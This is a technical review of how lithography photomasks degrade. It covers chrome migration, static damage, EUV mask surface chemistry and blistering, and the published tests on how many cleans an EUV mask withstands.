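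Routine inspection did not catch chrome migration at one fab, which discovered the problem only after it started measuring how line width varied across each printed chip. The line-width error grew with the mask's total exposure and was largest in the middle of the mask. Engineers suspected haze, but cleaning the back of the mask and replacing the pellicle made no difference, and cleaning the front helped only slightly. Electron microscopy then showed chromium oxide on the walls of the lines and a foot of oxide spreading from their base.

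The damage did not fit EFM, although EFM leaves a similar foot. The chrome on a dark-field mask is nearly continuous, so it is all at about the same voltage and has few gaps where a field can act. Induced fields are also strongest near the edge of the image, and the damage did not follow that pattern. Bruley and colleagues checked the histories of the affected masks and found no unusual events or faulty handling. They concluded that ordinary use caused the migration under certain conditions.

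Water vapour contributes to chrome migration. At one fab, some scanners used humid air and others used dry air, and masks went to whichever machine was free. The masks degraded more slowly when the fab kept each one to a single type of scanner. In a test chamber with a 193 nm laser, repeated changes between humid and dry air caused the fastest damage. Bruley and colleagues reproduced the migration in the laboratory and concluded that the only way to avoid it was to prevent reactions with water vapour.

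There are two explanations for the role of water. In one, ultraviolet light turns water on the quartz into strong oxidants, which convert the chromium into compounds that move easily. In the other, light loosens the chromium atoms, and the hydroxyl groups that water leaves on quartz attract them outward. Dry air should stop the damage in either case. Neither explanation makes clear why changing humidity is worse than steady humidity.

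The two kinds of migration can occur on the same mask. Levenson reported that Franklin Kalk, at the 2008 mask symposium, thought static fields contributed to the chrome feet but that the 193 nm dose and the air in the scanner mattered more. Kalk recommended replacing chrome with an opaque form of molybdenum silicide on critical layers.

### Ageing of molybdenum silicide

Molybdenum silicide also ages, but more slowly. In *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks*, Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues (2017) put two identical chip patterns for the contact holes of a 40 nm process on one phase-shift mask. They exposed one pattern to a 193 nm laser on a test bench and left the other unexposed.

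| Dose on the test bench | Change in CD on the mask | Predicted change in CD on the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kJ/cm² | About 7 nm | About 1.5 nm |
| 10 kJ/cm² | About 11 nm | About 2.5 nm |

Printed wafers confirmed the 2.5 nm change. The growth slowed in the second half of the test, probably because the oxide shielded the film beneath it. Most features still printed acceptably, but the process window shrank for the most difficult ones. Dufaye and colleagues suggest that the effect on wafers was slight because the oxide lets some light through. However, the scanner's fourfold reduction alone would turn 11 nm on the mask into 2.75 nm on the wafer, which accounts for most of the difference.

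The full dose was nominally equivalent to more than 32,000 wafers. But when Dufaye and colleagues compared the test mask with production masks, they found that half the dose had caused as much change as printing about 35,000 wafers, so the full dose may represent around 70,000. They advise fabs to monitor the CD carefully once a mask has printed more than 50,000 wafers.

Under electron microscopy, the test mask had the same oxide of molybdenum and silicon as a production mask that had printed 40,000 wafers, which is good evidence that the bench reproduced the real process. Static may add to such ageing. In *Aging study in advanced photomasks*, Servin, Belledent and colleagues (2010) aged two types of molybdenum silicide mask in a 193 nm scanner and described the damage as EFM, although exposure in a scanner does not separate the effect of a static field from that of the light.

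### Shielding, grounding and SEMI E163

The usual defence against static is to ground everything. The ESD Association's *Cleanroom ESD Control and Monitoring* recommends replacing insulators with grounded conductors or with dissipative materials, which conduct just enough to let charge drain away. It also sets a limit of 100 volts per inch for charged objects within 12 inches of a mask. That is about 3,900 volts per metre, nearly eight times the 500 volts per metre that the industry's roadmap gave as guidance for preventing EFM.

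Many fabs carry masks in pods of dissipative plastic, which take almost a second to cancel an outside field. They therefore largely shield the mask from slow changes in the field, but not from fast ones. Rider reports that a mask-shaped sensor recorded peaks of 26,000 volts per metre when carried in one of these pods through a fab with normal static controls. On another trip, unlocking the pod produced two spikes. The sensor averages over 50 milliseconds, so it understates the fastest pulses. In an all-metal pod, the reading stayed flat even when somebody rubbed the handle with a glove.

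Rider has an interest in selling better pods, which is a reason for caution, but other engineers also found weaknesses in plastic pods. At a mask centre in Dresden, sparks damaged a Canary reticle inside the most conductive plastic pod the engineers could obtain.

Rider's objection to grounding is more controversial. A ground contact fixes the voltage of the chrome it touches, usually the border, and leaves the isolated features floating. His simulations showed that grounding draws more of the surrounding field through the pattern and raises the voltages between features. Grounded machinery also disturbs the field as it moves. When a grounded robot arm picked up the charged sensor, the field reversed twice. The sensor remained charged because charge on quartz does not drain through a contact at the edge.

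Specialists in static control thought the simulations were wrong because grounding had worked well elsewhere in the industry. Rider says that experiments on production and test masks later confirmed the simulations. He accepts that spark damage fell sharply after fabs adopted grounding and dissipative pods along with other measures. Both can be true because grounding can prevent a spark between a tool and a mask while increasing the field inside the pattern. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much EFM occurs in production masks, and nobody has a figure for that.

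SEMI E163, a standard from the chip industry's association, SEMI, came about on Rider's initiative. Its 2012 edition is a guide to handling masks and other extremely sensitive items in designated areas. In *Electrostatic risk to reticles in the nanolithography era*, Rider (2016) presents the standard as a way to control the electric field, whereas older methods control charge and voltage. He regards a closed metal shield as the only fail-safe protection. For masks outside the pod, he advises fabs to neutralise them with ionised air after washing, before a grounded arm comes near. The ioniser has to stand well away from the mask's path, because a pulsed ioniser produces its own field.

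### The conductive films of an EUV mask

An EUV mask should largely avoid electric-field-induced migration (EFM) between neighbouring features. The conductive films beneath its absorber connect features that would be isolated on a 193 nm mask. This keeps the features at nearly the same voltage, so an outside field cannot create much of a voltage difference across the gaps.

This argument is based on the mask's structure, and there seems to be no published equivalent of Rider and Kalkur's test on an EUV mask. Some designs also have a trench through the mirror around the pattern to suppress stray reflections. The trench can electrically isolate the pattern from the rim, though it is far wider than the gaps in Rider and Kalkur's test. Static remains a contamination hazard because charged surfaces attract particles.

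### How far the damage can be repaired

Cleaning cannot replace chrome that a spark has vaporised. According to Rider, it does not correct EFM either, because it cannot restore the shape of a distorted line. Fabs usually suspect haze and send the mask out for cleaning. If the mask still fails, the mask shop reports a failed clean and the fab orders a new mask, often without learning the cause.

Chrome masks that have aged under 193 nm light have better prospects of recovery. Dufaye, Sartelli and colleagues (2011), in *Binary 193nm photomasks aging phenomenon study*, found oxide on the chrome walls of masks for 90 nm and 65 nm chips and investigated sulfate and ozone cleans to recover the CD. In 2017, Dufaye and colleagues reported that a standard clean at the mask shop, with a new pellicle, removes the oxide growth and returns the CD to its target. The fab that first found the problem had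 recovered only a little by cleaning, so the result may depend on the cleaning process or on how early the fab acts. Because the oxide contains chromium from the line itself, repeated growth and cleaning would presumably narrow the line eventually.

On the molybdenum silicide test mask, the same kind of cleaning changed the CD by no more than the measurement noise. The oxide is so chemically similar to the film that a clean strong enough to remove it would attack the pattern. A fab can adjust the scanner to compensate as long as the process window allows, but then it needs a new mask.

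## Exposure and storage of EUV masks in the TNO and imec tests

An EUV mask changes chemically in storage, and exposure in the scanner reverses much of that change while the first few wafers are printed. The Dutch research organisation TNO has studied this cycle with a test beam in Delft, and imec has looked for its effect on printed wafers. Tests with larger doses have also caused damage that exposure in a scanner cannot reverse.

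### What air and EUV light do to the surface

In air, oxygen oxidises the surface of the ruthenium capping layer, and hydrocarbon vapours settle loosely on top. In the scanner, EUV light can crack these hydrocarbons into carbon that sticks to the surface, while the hydrogen plasma removes carbon and oxide. Carbon should therefore build up only where hydrocarbons arrive faster than the plasma removes them.

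A carbon film 2 nm thick reduces the light by only about 2%, even though the light crosses it twice. Philipsen and colleagues consider 1 to 2 nm typical. They report that a film this thick has a negligible effect on random variation in CD and on the chance that a feature fails to print. It can still shift the average CD.

### Ten thousand wafers in less than a day

TNO's test facility, EBL2 (EUV Beam Line 2), has an EUV source, mirrors to collect the light, an exposure chamber and a robot that handles full-size masks. *First light and results on EBL2* (Koster, te Sligte and colleagues, 2017) describes it as suitable for simulating source powers of up to 500 W, which no scanner then offered. A laser and an electric discharge turn tin into a hot plasma, which emits the light. Ushio, the Japanese company that supplies the source, has worked with TNO on the facility since 2015, according to TNO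 (2026).

After an exposure, the robot moves the mask through vacuum to an X-ray photoelectron spectrometer, since in air the mask would start to oxidise again before the measurement. The X-rays knock electrons out of atoms in the top 10 nm or so, and the energy of these electrons shows which elements are present and whether they have combined with oxygen.

EBL2 can deliver a large dose quickly because it holds the mask still and keeps the beam on one spot a few millimetres across. In a scanner with a 250 W source, the bright strip on the mask has an intensity of about 45 mW/mm² (50 W over 11 cm²), more than twice the 17 to 18 mW/mm² that TNO used in an early mask test. But the strip covers less than a tenth of the pattern's length at any moment and goes dark between fields, so each point on the mask is unlit most of the time.

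*Study of EUV reticle storage effects through exposure on EBL2 and NXE* (Jonckheere, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported that, in less than a day, EBL2 could reproduce the effect of printing ten thousand wafers. TNO later estimated that a scanner printing around the clock with a single mask would need only two to four days to print that many. In a fab, though, each scanner switches between many masks, so one mask may need months.

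The exposure removed carbon and turned ruthenium oxide back into metal. The same changes appeared centimetres outside the beam, probably because atoms and ions from the hydrogen plasma spread beyond it. TNO's early mask test had given a similar result. In that test, the dose for about a thousand wafers cleaned the surface as well as a dose ten times larger, and critical dimensions changed no more in the exposed areas than elsewhere on the mask.

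*First results of EUV-scanner compatibility tests* (Stortelder, Ebeling and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements that separate the effect of the light from that of the plasma. In an experimental absorber made of ruthenium and tantalum, about half of the tantalum at the surface was oxide before exposure. Afterwards the share was about 20% in the beam and 26% at a point 5 mm outside it, so most of the reduction occurred without direct light.

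Storage outside the vacuum reversed the effects of cleaning. When Jonckheere and colleagues remeasured the mask, carbon had returned and the ruthenium had oxidised again. Philipsen and colleagues show results after one day in air, and Jonckheere and colleagues found that both carbon and oxidation kept increasing beyond a month.

After several weeks in air, the exposed spot was still detectable by reflectometry, which measures how much EUV light the mask reflects. The surface may have needed longer to return to its original state, or the exposure may have changed something deeper. In TNO's early test, rings of lower reflectivity surrounded the two spots with the highest doses, but it was unclear whether the exposure had caused them because nobody had measured the mask's reflectivity beforehand.

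### CD drift at the start of a batch

imec tested whether the surface chemistry affected printing by using its ASML scanner to print batches of ten wafers with 16 nm lines. Before each batch, the mask was stored in clean-room air, in extremely clean dry air or in the scanner's own vacuum store. The critical dimension (CD) drifted over the first wafers as the exposure cleaned the mask, and the drift depended on how the mask had been stored. Philipsen and colleagues report this cleaning effect for all storage conditions except vacuum.

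Jonckheere and colleagues call the drift small but significant. By a rough estimate, a nanometre or two of carbon could cause it. If a 1% change in dose changes the width of a 16 nm line by 0.1 nm, which is plausible for such a fine pattern, removing 2 nm of carbon would change the width by about 0.2 nm, a quarter of a 5% tolerance.

Very dry air worked well against haze on 193 nm masks, but it contains oxygen, which can oxidise ruthenium even without water. Vacuum storage excludes oxygen and most hydrocarbon vapour. Nitrogen might also prevent oxidation, but imec's comparison did not include it.

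Exposure reverses the drift, so cleaning the mask would shorten its life unnecessarily. Engineers who measure only the first wafer after a long period of storage may conclude that the mask has aged, when the tenth wafer would show that it has not.

### Blisters and changes beneath the surface

Hydrogen can also damage a mask permanently. Stortelder and colleagues explain that hydrogen atoms and ions can enter the films and recombine into molecules underneath. The pressure of the trapped gas lifts the film into a blister. If the blister bursts, flakes can land on the mask or on the scanner's mirrors. In 2017, engineers reported bulges on an EUV mask that had printed about 40,000 wafers, so such damage may also occur in production.

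Hayase, Ishida and colleagues at the University of Hyogo and the Japanese glassmaker AGC tested what makes blisters form in *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*. They exposed fragments of masks and of blanks (unpatterned masks) to an intense EUV beam from a synchrotron. AGC had deliberately weakened the adhesion of the films on some of its blanks. The wafer equivalents below are rough minimums, based on the conversion from Stortelder and colleagues of about 6.4 kJ/cm² per thousand wafers.

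| Fragment | Hydrogen | Water vapour | Dose at first blister | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGC blank, weakened | 70 Pa | None | 230 kJ/cm² | 36,000 |
| AGC blank, weakened | 5 Pa | None | No blister in 8 hours | More than 160,000 |
| AGC blank, weakened | 5 Pa | 0.001 Pa | 622 kJ/cm² | 97,000 |
| AGC blank, standard | 70 Pa | 0.001 Pa | No blister by 986 kJ/cm² | More than 150,000 |
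| Mask on another maker's blank | 5 Pa | None | 179 kJ/cm² | 28,000 |
| Mask on another maker's blank | 5 Pa | 0.001 Pa | 109 kJ/cm² | 17,000 |

The last dose is doubtful, because the intensity and duration that Hayase and colleagues give for that run multiply to 136 kJ/cm², or about 21,000 wafers. Whichever dose is correct, a trace of water made the mask blister between a quarter and two fifths sooner. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to oxidation, which weakens the bond between the films. Electron microscopy showed that the ruthenium had separated from the silicon layer just below it, which neither exposure nor cleaning can reverse.

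The differences between the fragments are larger than the effect of water, so how a manufacturer makes the blank may matter more to mask life than small changes in the scanner's atmosphere. Two of the researchers work for AGC, and the fragments that blistered earliest at 5 Pa were not on AGC blanks, so an independent comparison would be useful. The beam was up to ten times as intense as the light in a 250 W scanner, and these wafer equivalents do not predict when an ordinary mask will fail.

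The mirror can also change. If its molybdenum and silicon films mix at their boundaries and each pair becomes 1% thinner, the wavelength it reflects best also falls by 1%, or about 0.13 nm. Because the mirror reflects a band only about half a nanometre wide, the mask would then be slightly mismatched to the rest of the optics.

Surface spectroscopy cannot detect changes deep in a mask's films. In *Novel metrology for mask degradation* (2024), de Rooij-Lohmann, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for methods that can. They cut up two blanks, one with an absorber and one without, and tested the methods on pieces that they had degraded by heating. The most promising method was depth profiling, in which an ion beam gradually strips away the films and the spectrometer analyses each new surface. It revealed several changes, near the surface and deeper. More energetic X-rays, which can probe deeper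 without stripping, gave too noisy a signal. An infrared version of the atomic force microscope gave clear signals that were hard to interpret. Because the pieces were degraded by heat rather than years of exposure, the results are better evidence of how the instruments perform than of how masks age in a fab.

The work was part of a European project, described in CORDIS's *14 Anstrom CMOS IC technology*, in which imec coordinated new ways to measure the degradation of EUV masks. Jonckheere and colleagues (2025) addressed the consequences for simulation in *Actualizing EUV mask model during a reticle's life through TEM/EDX analysis*. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice of the mask to show the thickness of each film, and the X-rays that the slice gives off identify its elements.

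Chipmakers need these details because they simulate how a pattern will print and adjust it before they order the mask. The simulation assumes a thickness and a composition for every film. If oxide grows on the absorber or the mirror layers mix, the real mask shifts the intensity and phase of the light in ways that a model of a new mask omits. Engineers could update the model to predict how an old mask prints, but taking a slice to measure the films damages the mask. They would have to apply measurements from masks they have cut to those still in use.

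Philipsen and colleagues report that a rougher mirror surface, which they treat as a form of ageing, makes the printed CD more variable, but they found the effect small at typical levels of roughness.

### How far a fast test can replace long use

Accelerated exposure is a good way to rule out unsuitable materials. TNO's *Semicon equipment lifetime* offers such tests to companies that want to know whether a new mask material is compatible with EUV machines. Stortelder and colleagues exposed four candidate absorbers to hydrogen plasma for 24 hours, equivalent to at least 250,000 wafers. They then exposed two of them in EBL2 for six hours, equivalent to at least 150,000 wafers or one to two months of printing. The films survived with only a few isolated blisters.

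Those blisters seem to have started at dirt or flaws in the coating. Pictures taken before the exposure already showed marks at two of the three sites on the ruthenium-tantalum film. A particle that a fab could have removed might therefore cause permanent damage if it stays on the mask. A clean test sample may also last longer than a mask that has been handled for months.

The test conditions also differed from those in a scanner. Stortelder and colleagues raised the intensity to 450 mW/mm² to fit the dose into six hours. They also raised the hydrogen pressure to 40 Pa, about eight times the usual level, because the plasma would otherwise have been too weak. Hayase and colleagues found that weakened blanks blistered at lower doses when the pressure was higher, so the raised pressure was probably harsher than normal use. But the samples had no pattern, so they lacked the edges and exposed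 ruthenium of a real mask.

A scanner fires 50,000 pulses a second, so the plasma from one pulse has not died away when the next arrives, and plasma builds up over the first 10 to 20 pulses, according to Stodolna, Mechielsen and colleagues (2024) in *Novel low-temperature and high-flux hydrogen plasma source for extreme-ultraviolet lithography applications*. EBL2 fired about 3,000 pulses a second in these tests, which gave the plasma much longer to decay. TNO and ASML have been working to bring the test conditions closer to those at the mask in a scanner, according to CORDIS. SPIE's 2025 proceedings describe the first trial at EBL2 of a different form of acceleration, which applies a voltage to the mask, presumably to draw in ions more strongly.

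Converting a dose into wafers can be misleading for surface reactions. In the six-hour test, a camera first showed the beam's imprint on the ruthenium-tantalum film, probably from carbon loss, after about two minutes. The dose by then was equivalent to more than 800 wafers, yet the mask in imec's scanner lost its contamination over the first few wafers of a batch. The comparison is rough because the films differed and the camera took only about one picture a minute.

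A single long exposure also does not reproduce a mask's repeated trips in and out of the scanner. Stortelder and colleagues expect the surface to oxidise again each time the mask returns to air. A mask that prints 10,000 wafers in batches of 25 could go through this cycle 400 times, compared with once in a continuous test. Repeated oxidation and reduction might gradually weaken the capping layer even if each cycle looks reversible. In a fab, the mask also picks up particles, which the hydrogen flow can carry onto it (*Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners*, 2019), and goes through cleaning baths that can attack the ruthenium.

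## Repeated cleaning of EUV masks from the Berkeley tests to Micron

Hydrogen in the scanner can strip carbon and oxide from an EUV mask, but particles that cause printing defects usually have to be washed off. The cleaning liquids touch the mask's pattern, and only 2 or 3 nm of ruthenium separates them from the mirror. Published tests differ on how many cleans a mask can withstand. In some, printing got worse within ten cleans, while in one the ruthenium survived a hundred.

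Engineers also aimed for different numbers of cleans. In *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, George, Chen and colleagues expected that a mask might need twenty or more. Two papers from SUSS MicroTec, a German maker of mask-cleaning machines, put the figure at up to about a hundred: *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* (Singh, Dietze and Dress, 2013) and *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* (Dattilo, Dietze and Hsu, 2016). No EUV pellicles were on sale at the time, so the company assumed that dirt would often reach the pattern.

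### The steps of a clean

*Preserving Printed Wafer CD Stability in High-Frequency EUVL Mask Cleaning* (Wähler, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a cleaning sequence from imec and HamaTech, which later became SUSS's mask-cleaning division. Other wet cleans use much the same steps with different liquids.

| Step | What the machine does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surface preparation | Shines ultraviolet light on the wet mask so that liquids spread evenly | The ruthenium oxidises, and the lamp heats the films |
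| Organic removal | Breaks down carbon and other organic dirt with sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide, or with ultraviolet light and ozonated water | The acid mixture eats into the absorber; ozone and radicals attack the ruthenium |
| Particle removal | Sends megasonic waves (sound at around a million cycles a second) through a cleaning liquid | Collapsing bubbles pit the ruthenium or break fine lines |
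| Ion removal | Rinses the mask with pure water, sometimes hot | The ruthenium can crack and peel |
| Drying | Removes the water and keeps the mask in filtered air | Droplets leave residue where they dry |

The sound waves make tiny bubbles in the liquid. Bubbles that pulsate without collapsing stir the liquid next to the mask, and the drag rolls particles off the surface. Bubbles that collapse send out shock waves, which also dislodge particles but can pit the ruthenium.

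The gas in the bubble affects whether it collapses, and the liquid can also cause chemical damage. Singh and colleagues tested several liquids on blanks with a bare ruthenium surface and on 193 nm masks with very fine lines. Dilute ammonia broke more lines, but at high power dilute hydrogen peroxide made more pits, because it also turns ruthenium into an oxide that evaporates. A recipe that is safe for a 193 nm mask may therefore be wrong for an EUV mask. Water with dissolved hydrogen made fewer pits than SC1, the usual mixture of ammonia, peroxide and water. SUSS's liquid, identified only as "Chemical A", made no pits at low power and removed about 60% more particles than SC1, by the company's account.

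In an editorial in the same newsletter issue as the paper by Dattilo and colleagues, Zhenxing Han of Micron argued that gentler chemistry makes physical cleaning more important. He favoured sound at higher frequencies, where it takes more power to make bubbles collapse and the moving liquid reaches closer to the surface. He also reported that attempts to suppress bubble collapse had made cleaning less effective.

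### The SEMATECH Berkeley series

Around 2010, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Intel, with support from Sematech, began repeatedly cleaning one EUV mask. George, Baclea-an and colleagues reported on the first eight cleans in *EUV mask surface cleaning effects on lithography process performance*. They started with two new masks of the same design, each with a 2.5 nm ruthenium cap, and kept one as a reference. They cleaned the other with sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide, a water rinse, and SC1 with megasonic waves.

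Every few cleans, they printed both masks on the same day with a small research exposure tool at the laboratory's synchrotron. They used 11 focus settings and 11 doses, which together map out the process window. From the prints they worked out the exposure latitude (how far the dose can vary before the line width leaves a band of plus or minus 10%), the depth of focus and the roughness of the line edges. The results for lines 36 nm wide show why the reference mask was necessary:

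| | Cleaned mask, 8 cleans | Reference, same stage | Cleaned mask, 22 cleans | Reference, same stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure latitude | 14.0% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 18.8% |
| Depth of focus | 309 nm | 181 nm | 252 nm | 271 nm |
| Edge roughness | 4.01 nm | 4.48 nm | 3.65 nm | 3.21 nm |
| Printed line width | 36.1 nm | 35.4 nm | 34.6 nm | 35.3 nm |

Exposure latitude rose on both the cleaned mask and the reference mask between the eighth and 22nd cleans, so the tool or the resist must have changed. Without the reference, cleaning would seem to have improved the mask. The reference's low depth of focus in the test after eight cleans came from a focusing error. The cleaned mask printed edges 0.47 nm smoother than the reference did after eight cleans and 0.44 nm rougher after 22, but both differences are close to the measurement uncertainty of 0.4 nm.

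The mask's surface also stayed smooth, with a roughness of 0.069 nm at the start and 0.064 nm after 18 cleans in the range that blank makers check. A companion plate that went through the same process had lost no reflectivity after 23 cleans. An older mask that the group had cleaned aggressively on purpose printed clearly rougher lines afterwards, which showed that the method could detect serious damage.

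After 33 cleans, the Berkeley researchers still found minimal degradation in printing, roughness and reflectivity. They then took the mask to 50 and 75 cleans and added a test to separate mask damage from resist noise, in which they printed the same line repeatedly at one dose and focus and compared its edges. Resist noise differs from print to print, but a notch in the mask appears in every print, so the edges should match more closely as the mask gets worse. The abstract for these last two stages describes the method but not the findings, so it doesn't show whether the mask still printed well after 75 cleans.

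Two features of the series limit how useful it is to a fab. The uncertainty in printed line width was about 2 nm, more than the 1.25 nm tolerance of a 25 nm line. The mask also printed only test wafers between cleans, so it never had the months of exposure to EUV light and hydrogen that a production mask receives.

### A recipe that passed on the mask and failed on the wafer

HamaTech's first recipe performed well on nearly every measurement of the mask itself. Thirty cleans did not reduce the reflectivity of unpatterned blanks, and each clean removed less than 0.03 nm of ruthenium. On patterned masks, line width hardly changed over thirty cleans.

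When Wähler and colleagues printed the masks on an early ASML scanner, however, the printed CD had changed slightly after four cleans and severely after ten. Electron microscope images then showed that the mirror's surface had cracked in some places and was peeling in others, while parts of the same mask looked undamaged.

To find the cause, they first removed the ozone from the recipe and cleaned two masks ten times each. One mask printed as before, but the other still shifted about a third as much as with the original recipe. They then repeated individual steps ten times. Neither ultraviolet light with plain water nor the megasonic steps made a measurable difference. But a single hot-water rinse shifted the printed CD severely, and ten rinses shifted it further. They reported the hot-rinse test only for the more vulnerable mask. If that mask had already been through the full recipe, earlier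 damage may have exaggerated the effect.

HamaTech dropped the hot rinse. With the revised recipe, the printed CD fell after the first clean, probably because carbon came off, and then stayed steady up to the fifteenth. On the mask, the line width changed by less than 0.1 nm per clean over 32 cleans. Changes of that size could still add up to 3.2 nm on the mask and 0.8 nm on the wafer, almost two thirds of the tolerance for a 25 nm line. The microscope also showed bumps a few nanometres high, which nobody had yet explained.

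### Why ruthenium peels

Research over the next few years offered a likely reason for the damage from hot water. Jang, John and colleagues (2014), in *Ruthenium (Ru) peeling and predicting robustness of the capping layer*, traced the peeling to oxygen from the air or the cleaning liquid. A 2.5 nm cap is only about a dozen atoms thick, and some oxygen gets through to the silicon film below:

Si + O₂ → SiO₂

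The oxide takes up more than twice the volume of the silicon it replaces. It pushes the ruthenium cap upwards, and the stress eventually tears the cap off. Jang and colleagues calculated how far the cap should rise, and their result agreed with electron microscope cross-sections. They saw peeling after heating as well as after cleaning with ultraviolet light. Heat generally helps atoms diffuse, so a hot rinse could easily speed up the process. The mercury lamps in some cleaning machines also give off infrared light, which warms the films.

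The absorber shields the ruthenium beneath it, so the peeling occurs in the open areas, which have to reflect light. Chen writes in *Mask Contamination*, a commentary on recent EUV research, that TSMC reported the same sequence in 2025: oxygen passed through the cap during cleaning, silicon oxide grew, and the open areas peeled. TSMC was evaluating new capping layers at the time, which suggests that ruthenium was still a weak point more than a decade after the first reports. Jang and colleagues had already proposed adding a film of boron carbide between the ruthenium and the silicon, which made the structure at least three times as durable in their tests.

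Oxygen can also attack the ruthenium directly. In strongly oxidising conditions, the metal forms ruthenium tetroxide, which boils at 40 °C and evaporates. Dattilo and colleagues reasoned that an alkaline liquid would make this less likely, and repeated the final cleaning step in each of three liquids. After 100 cycles in the acidic liquid (pH 4 to 6), the ruthenium had peeled badly near the top and bottom of the mask but was intact in the centre. In the roughly neutral liquid, it was intact after 30 cycles but peeling after 60. After 100 cycles in the alkaline liquid (pH 10 to 12), nothing had peeled and only one spot had become rougher.

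This is the best published support for the target of 100 cleans, but SUSS repeated only the final step of the clean and judged the mask by microscope images, without printing a wafer. The test mask had a single pair of molybdenum and silicon films, while a real mask has 40 or more pairs. For the alkaline liquid, Dattilo and colleagues chose a base with unusually large ions because these might block the path to the silicon. They acknowledge that the liquid's success may owe as much to those ions as to its pH.

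SUSS's claim about reflectivity is also less reassuring than it sounds, because reflectivity may rise as a mirror loses its protective cap. Singh and colleagues measured an average increase of 0.04 percentage points per clean over 70 cleans with Chemical A, or 2.8 points in total. A nanometre of ruthenium absorbs roughly 3% of the light over its two passes, so one explanation for the rise is that the cap had lost more than a nanometre.

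Masks from different makers also differ in how easily they peel. Dattilo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the plasma etch that cuts the absorber pattern, which can weaken the ruthenium it uncovers. That would explain why HamaTech's blanks, which had never been etched, survived thirty cleans when patterned masks did not. It also fits with the centre of the acid-cleaned mask staying intact, since an etch rarely acts evenly across a plate.

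### Absorber loss in sulfuric acid and peroxide

Lee, Choi and colleagues on Samsung's mask team reported in *Chemical improvement of EUV ruthenium capping layer against active oxygen* that ruthenium withstands the traditional mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide (SPM), but the tantalum-based absorber has limited resistance to it. Cleaning with active oxygen or hydroxyl radicals puts the ruthenium at risk instead. A mask shop therefore has to risk damaging one of the two materials or find another cleaning liquid.

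In another Samsung test, *Effect of SPM-based cleaning POR on EUV mask performance*, a mask went through 30 SPM-based cleans and 20 rounds of exposure in an early EUV scanner. Its quality and printing did not change significantly, except for the CD of the mask pattern. Chen interprets a later Samsung study as showing that SPM can affect the absorber CD after as few as ten cleans.

That study, *Film loss-free cleaning chemicals for EUV mask lifetime elongation* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2015), describes the loss of tantalum absorber in SPM as severe and SPM as not very good at removing the carbon that EUV light deposits. Choi and colleagues screened several hundred combinations of chemicals and additives at different temperatures and times. They report that the best ones removed carbon better and caused almost no film loss, and they followed the masks over 50 cleans. Choi and colleagues,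 some of whom were SUSS employees, were assessing chemicals they had developed themselves.

The Berkeley mask also went through SPM 22 times, apparently without losing absorber, but microscope images of the mask leave some doubt. The lines that print at 36 nm measured 174.2 nm on the mask before the first clean and 168.0 nm after the last. A production scanner would shrink that 6.2 nm difference to about 1.6 nm on the wafer, which exceeds the tolerance of a 25 nm line. However, the lines that print at 40 nm seemed to grow by 3.5 nm, and George and colleagues put the changes within the microscope's 5% error. The images do not establish that SPM thinned the lines, but a loss as large as the one Samsung was worried about could have gone undetected.

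### Micron's test of a low-n absorber

Newer EUV masks often use a low-n absorber, whose refractive index (n) is further below 1 than that of the usual tantalum compounds. Light that passes through such a film, reflects from the mirror and passes through again comes out noticeably out of step with the light from the open areas. Where the two overlap, they partly cancel, which sharpens the image. For light arriving almost straight on, the shift in phase is approximately:

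phase shift = 720° × (1 − n) × thickness ÷ wavelength

Each nanometre of absorber shifts the phase by about 5.3° at a refractive index of 0.90 and by about 2.7° at 0.95, which is typical of a tantalum absorber. Losing a nanometre from the top of a low-n film would therefore disturb the phase about twice as much as losing one from a tantalum film.

In 2025 Vineet Nair and colleagues at Micron published a study of how repeated cleaning changes such masks. Chen calls it the most recent comprehensive work on the subject. According to Chen's summary, a single clean was enough to affect the CD and sidewall profile of the low-n absorber, and after ten cleans some vulnerable two-dimensional features (shapes such as line ends, rather than long parallel lines) had lost significant depth of focus and exposure latitude.

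Chen's summary does not give the size of these losses or the cleaning chemicals. A change after one clean could be a harmless shift that a fab can correct by adjusting the dose, like the first-clean shift that HamaTech and imec saw. The loss after ten cleans is more serious, because a fab cannot restore a shrunken process window by adjusting the scanner.

The title of the Micron study refers to a stochastic process window, a stricter test than the one at Berkeley. It requires the right average line width and very few random failures of individual features, such as a contact hole that doesn't open. A wafer has billions of features, so these failures can ruin chips even when the average width is right.

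Chen treats ten cleans as the life of an EUV mask, which at his assumed rate of one clean every two weeks would mean replacing it about twice a year. The findings he cites do not require so short a life, since a layer without the vulnerable shapes might print well for longer, and a fab might accept a smaller window on a layer with margin to spare. Memory makers have less margin than most. Nair writes in *Mask-Wafer Co-Optimization for High-NA EUV Readiness in Advanced DRAM* that variation limits are significantly tighter for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, than for comparable logic chips. He attributes about 20% of the variation on the wafer to the mask and expects that share to grow.

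### How many cleans a mask survives

Much of the disagreement over how many cleanings an EUV mask can survive can be explained by what the engineers checked. The number tends to be lower when the check is closer to what a fab needs from the mask.

| What the engineers checked | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ruthenium peeled | Dattilo and colleagues, alkaline final step | No peeling by 100 cleans |
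| Line width on the mask | Singh and colleagues, Chemical A | No lasting shift by 50 |
| Simple printed lines, small research tool | Berkeley series | Minimal change by 33 |
| Printed CD, early full-field scanner | Wähler and colleagues, revised recipe | Stable from the first clean to the fifteenth |
| Focus and dose margin of difficult shapes | Micron, as Chen reports it | Significant loss in some by 10 |

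The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from HamaTech's first recipe, because the cleaning process was the same throughout. The line width on the mask still passed after thirty cleans, but the printed CD failed within ten. Measuring only the mask would have overestimated its life at least threefold.

Several of the counts are also minimums. The Berkeley mask went on to 75 cleans after the good result at 33, and HamaTech's wafer test ended at 15 cleans, so both masks might have kept printing well for longer. Micron's count of ten is not a minimum, because some features had already lost margin by then.

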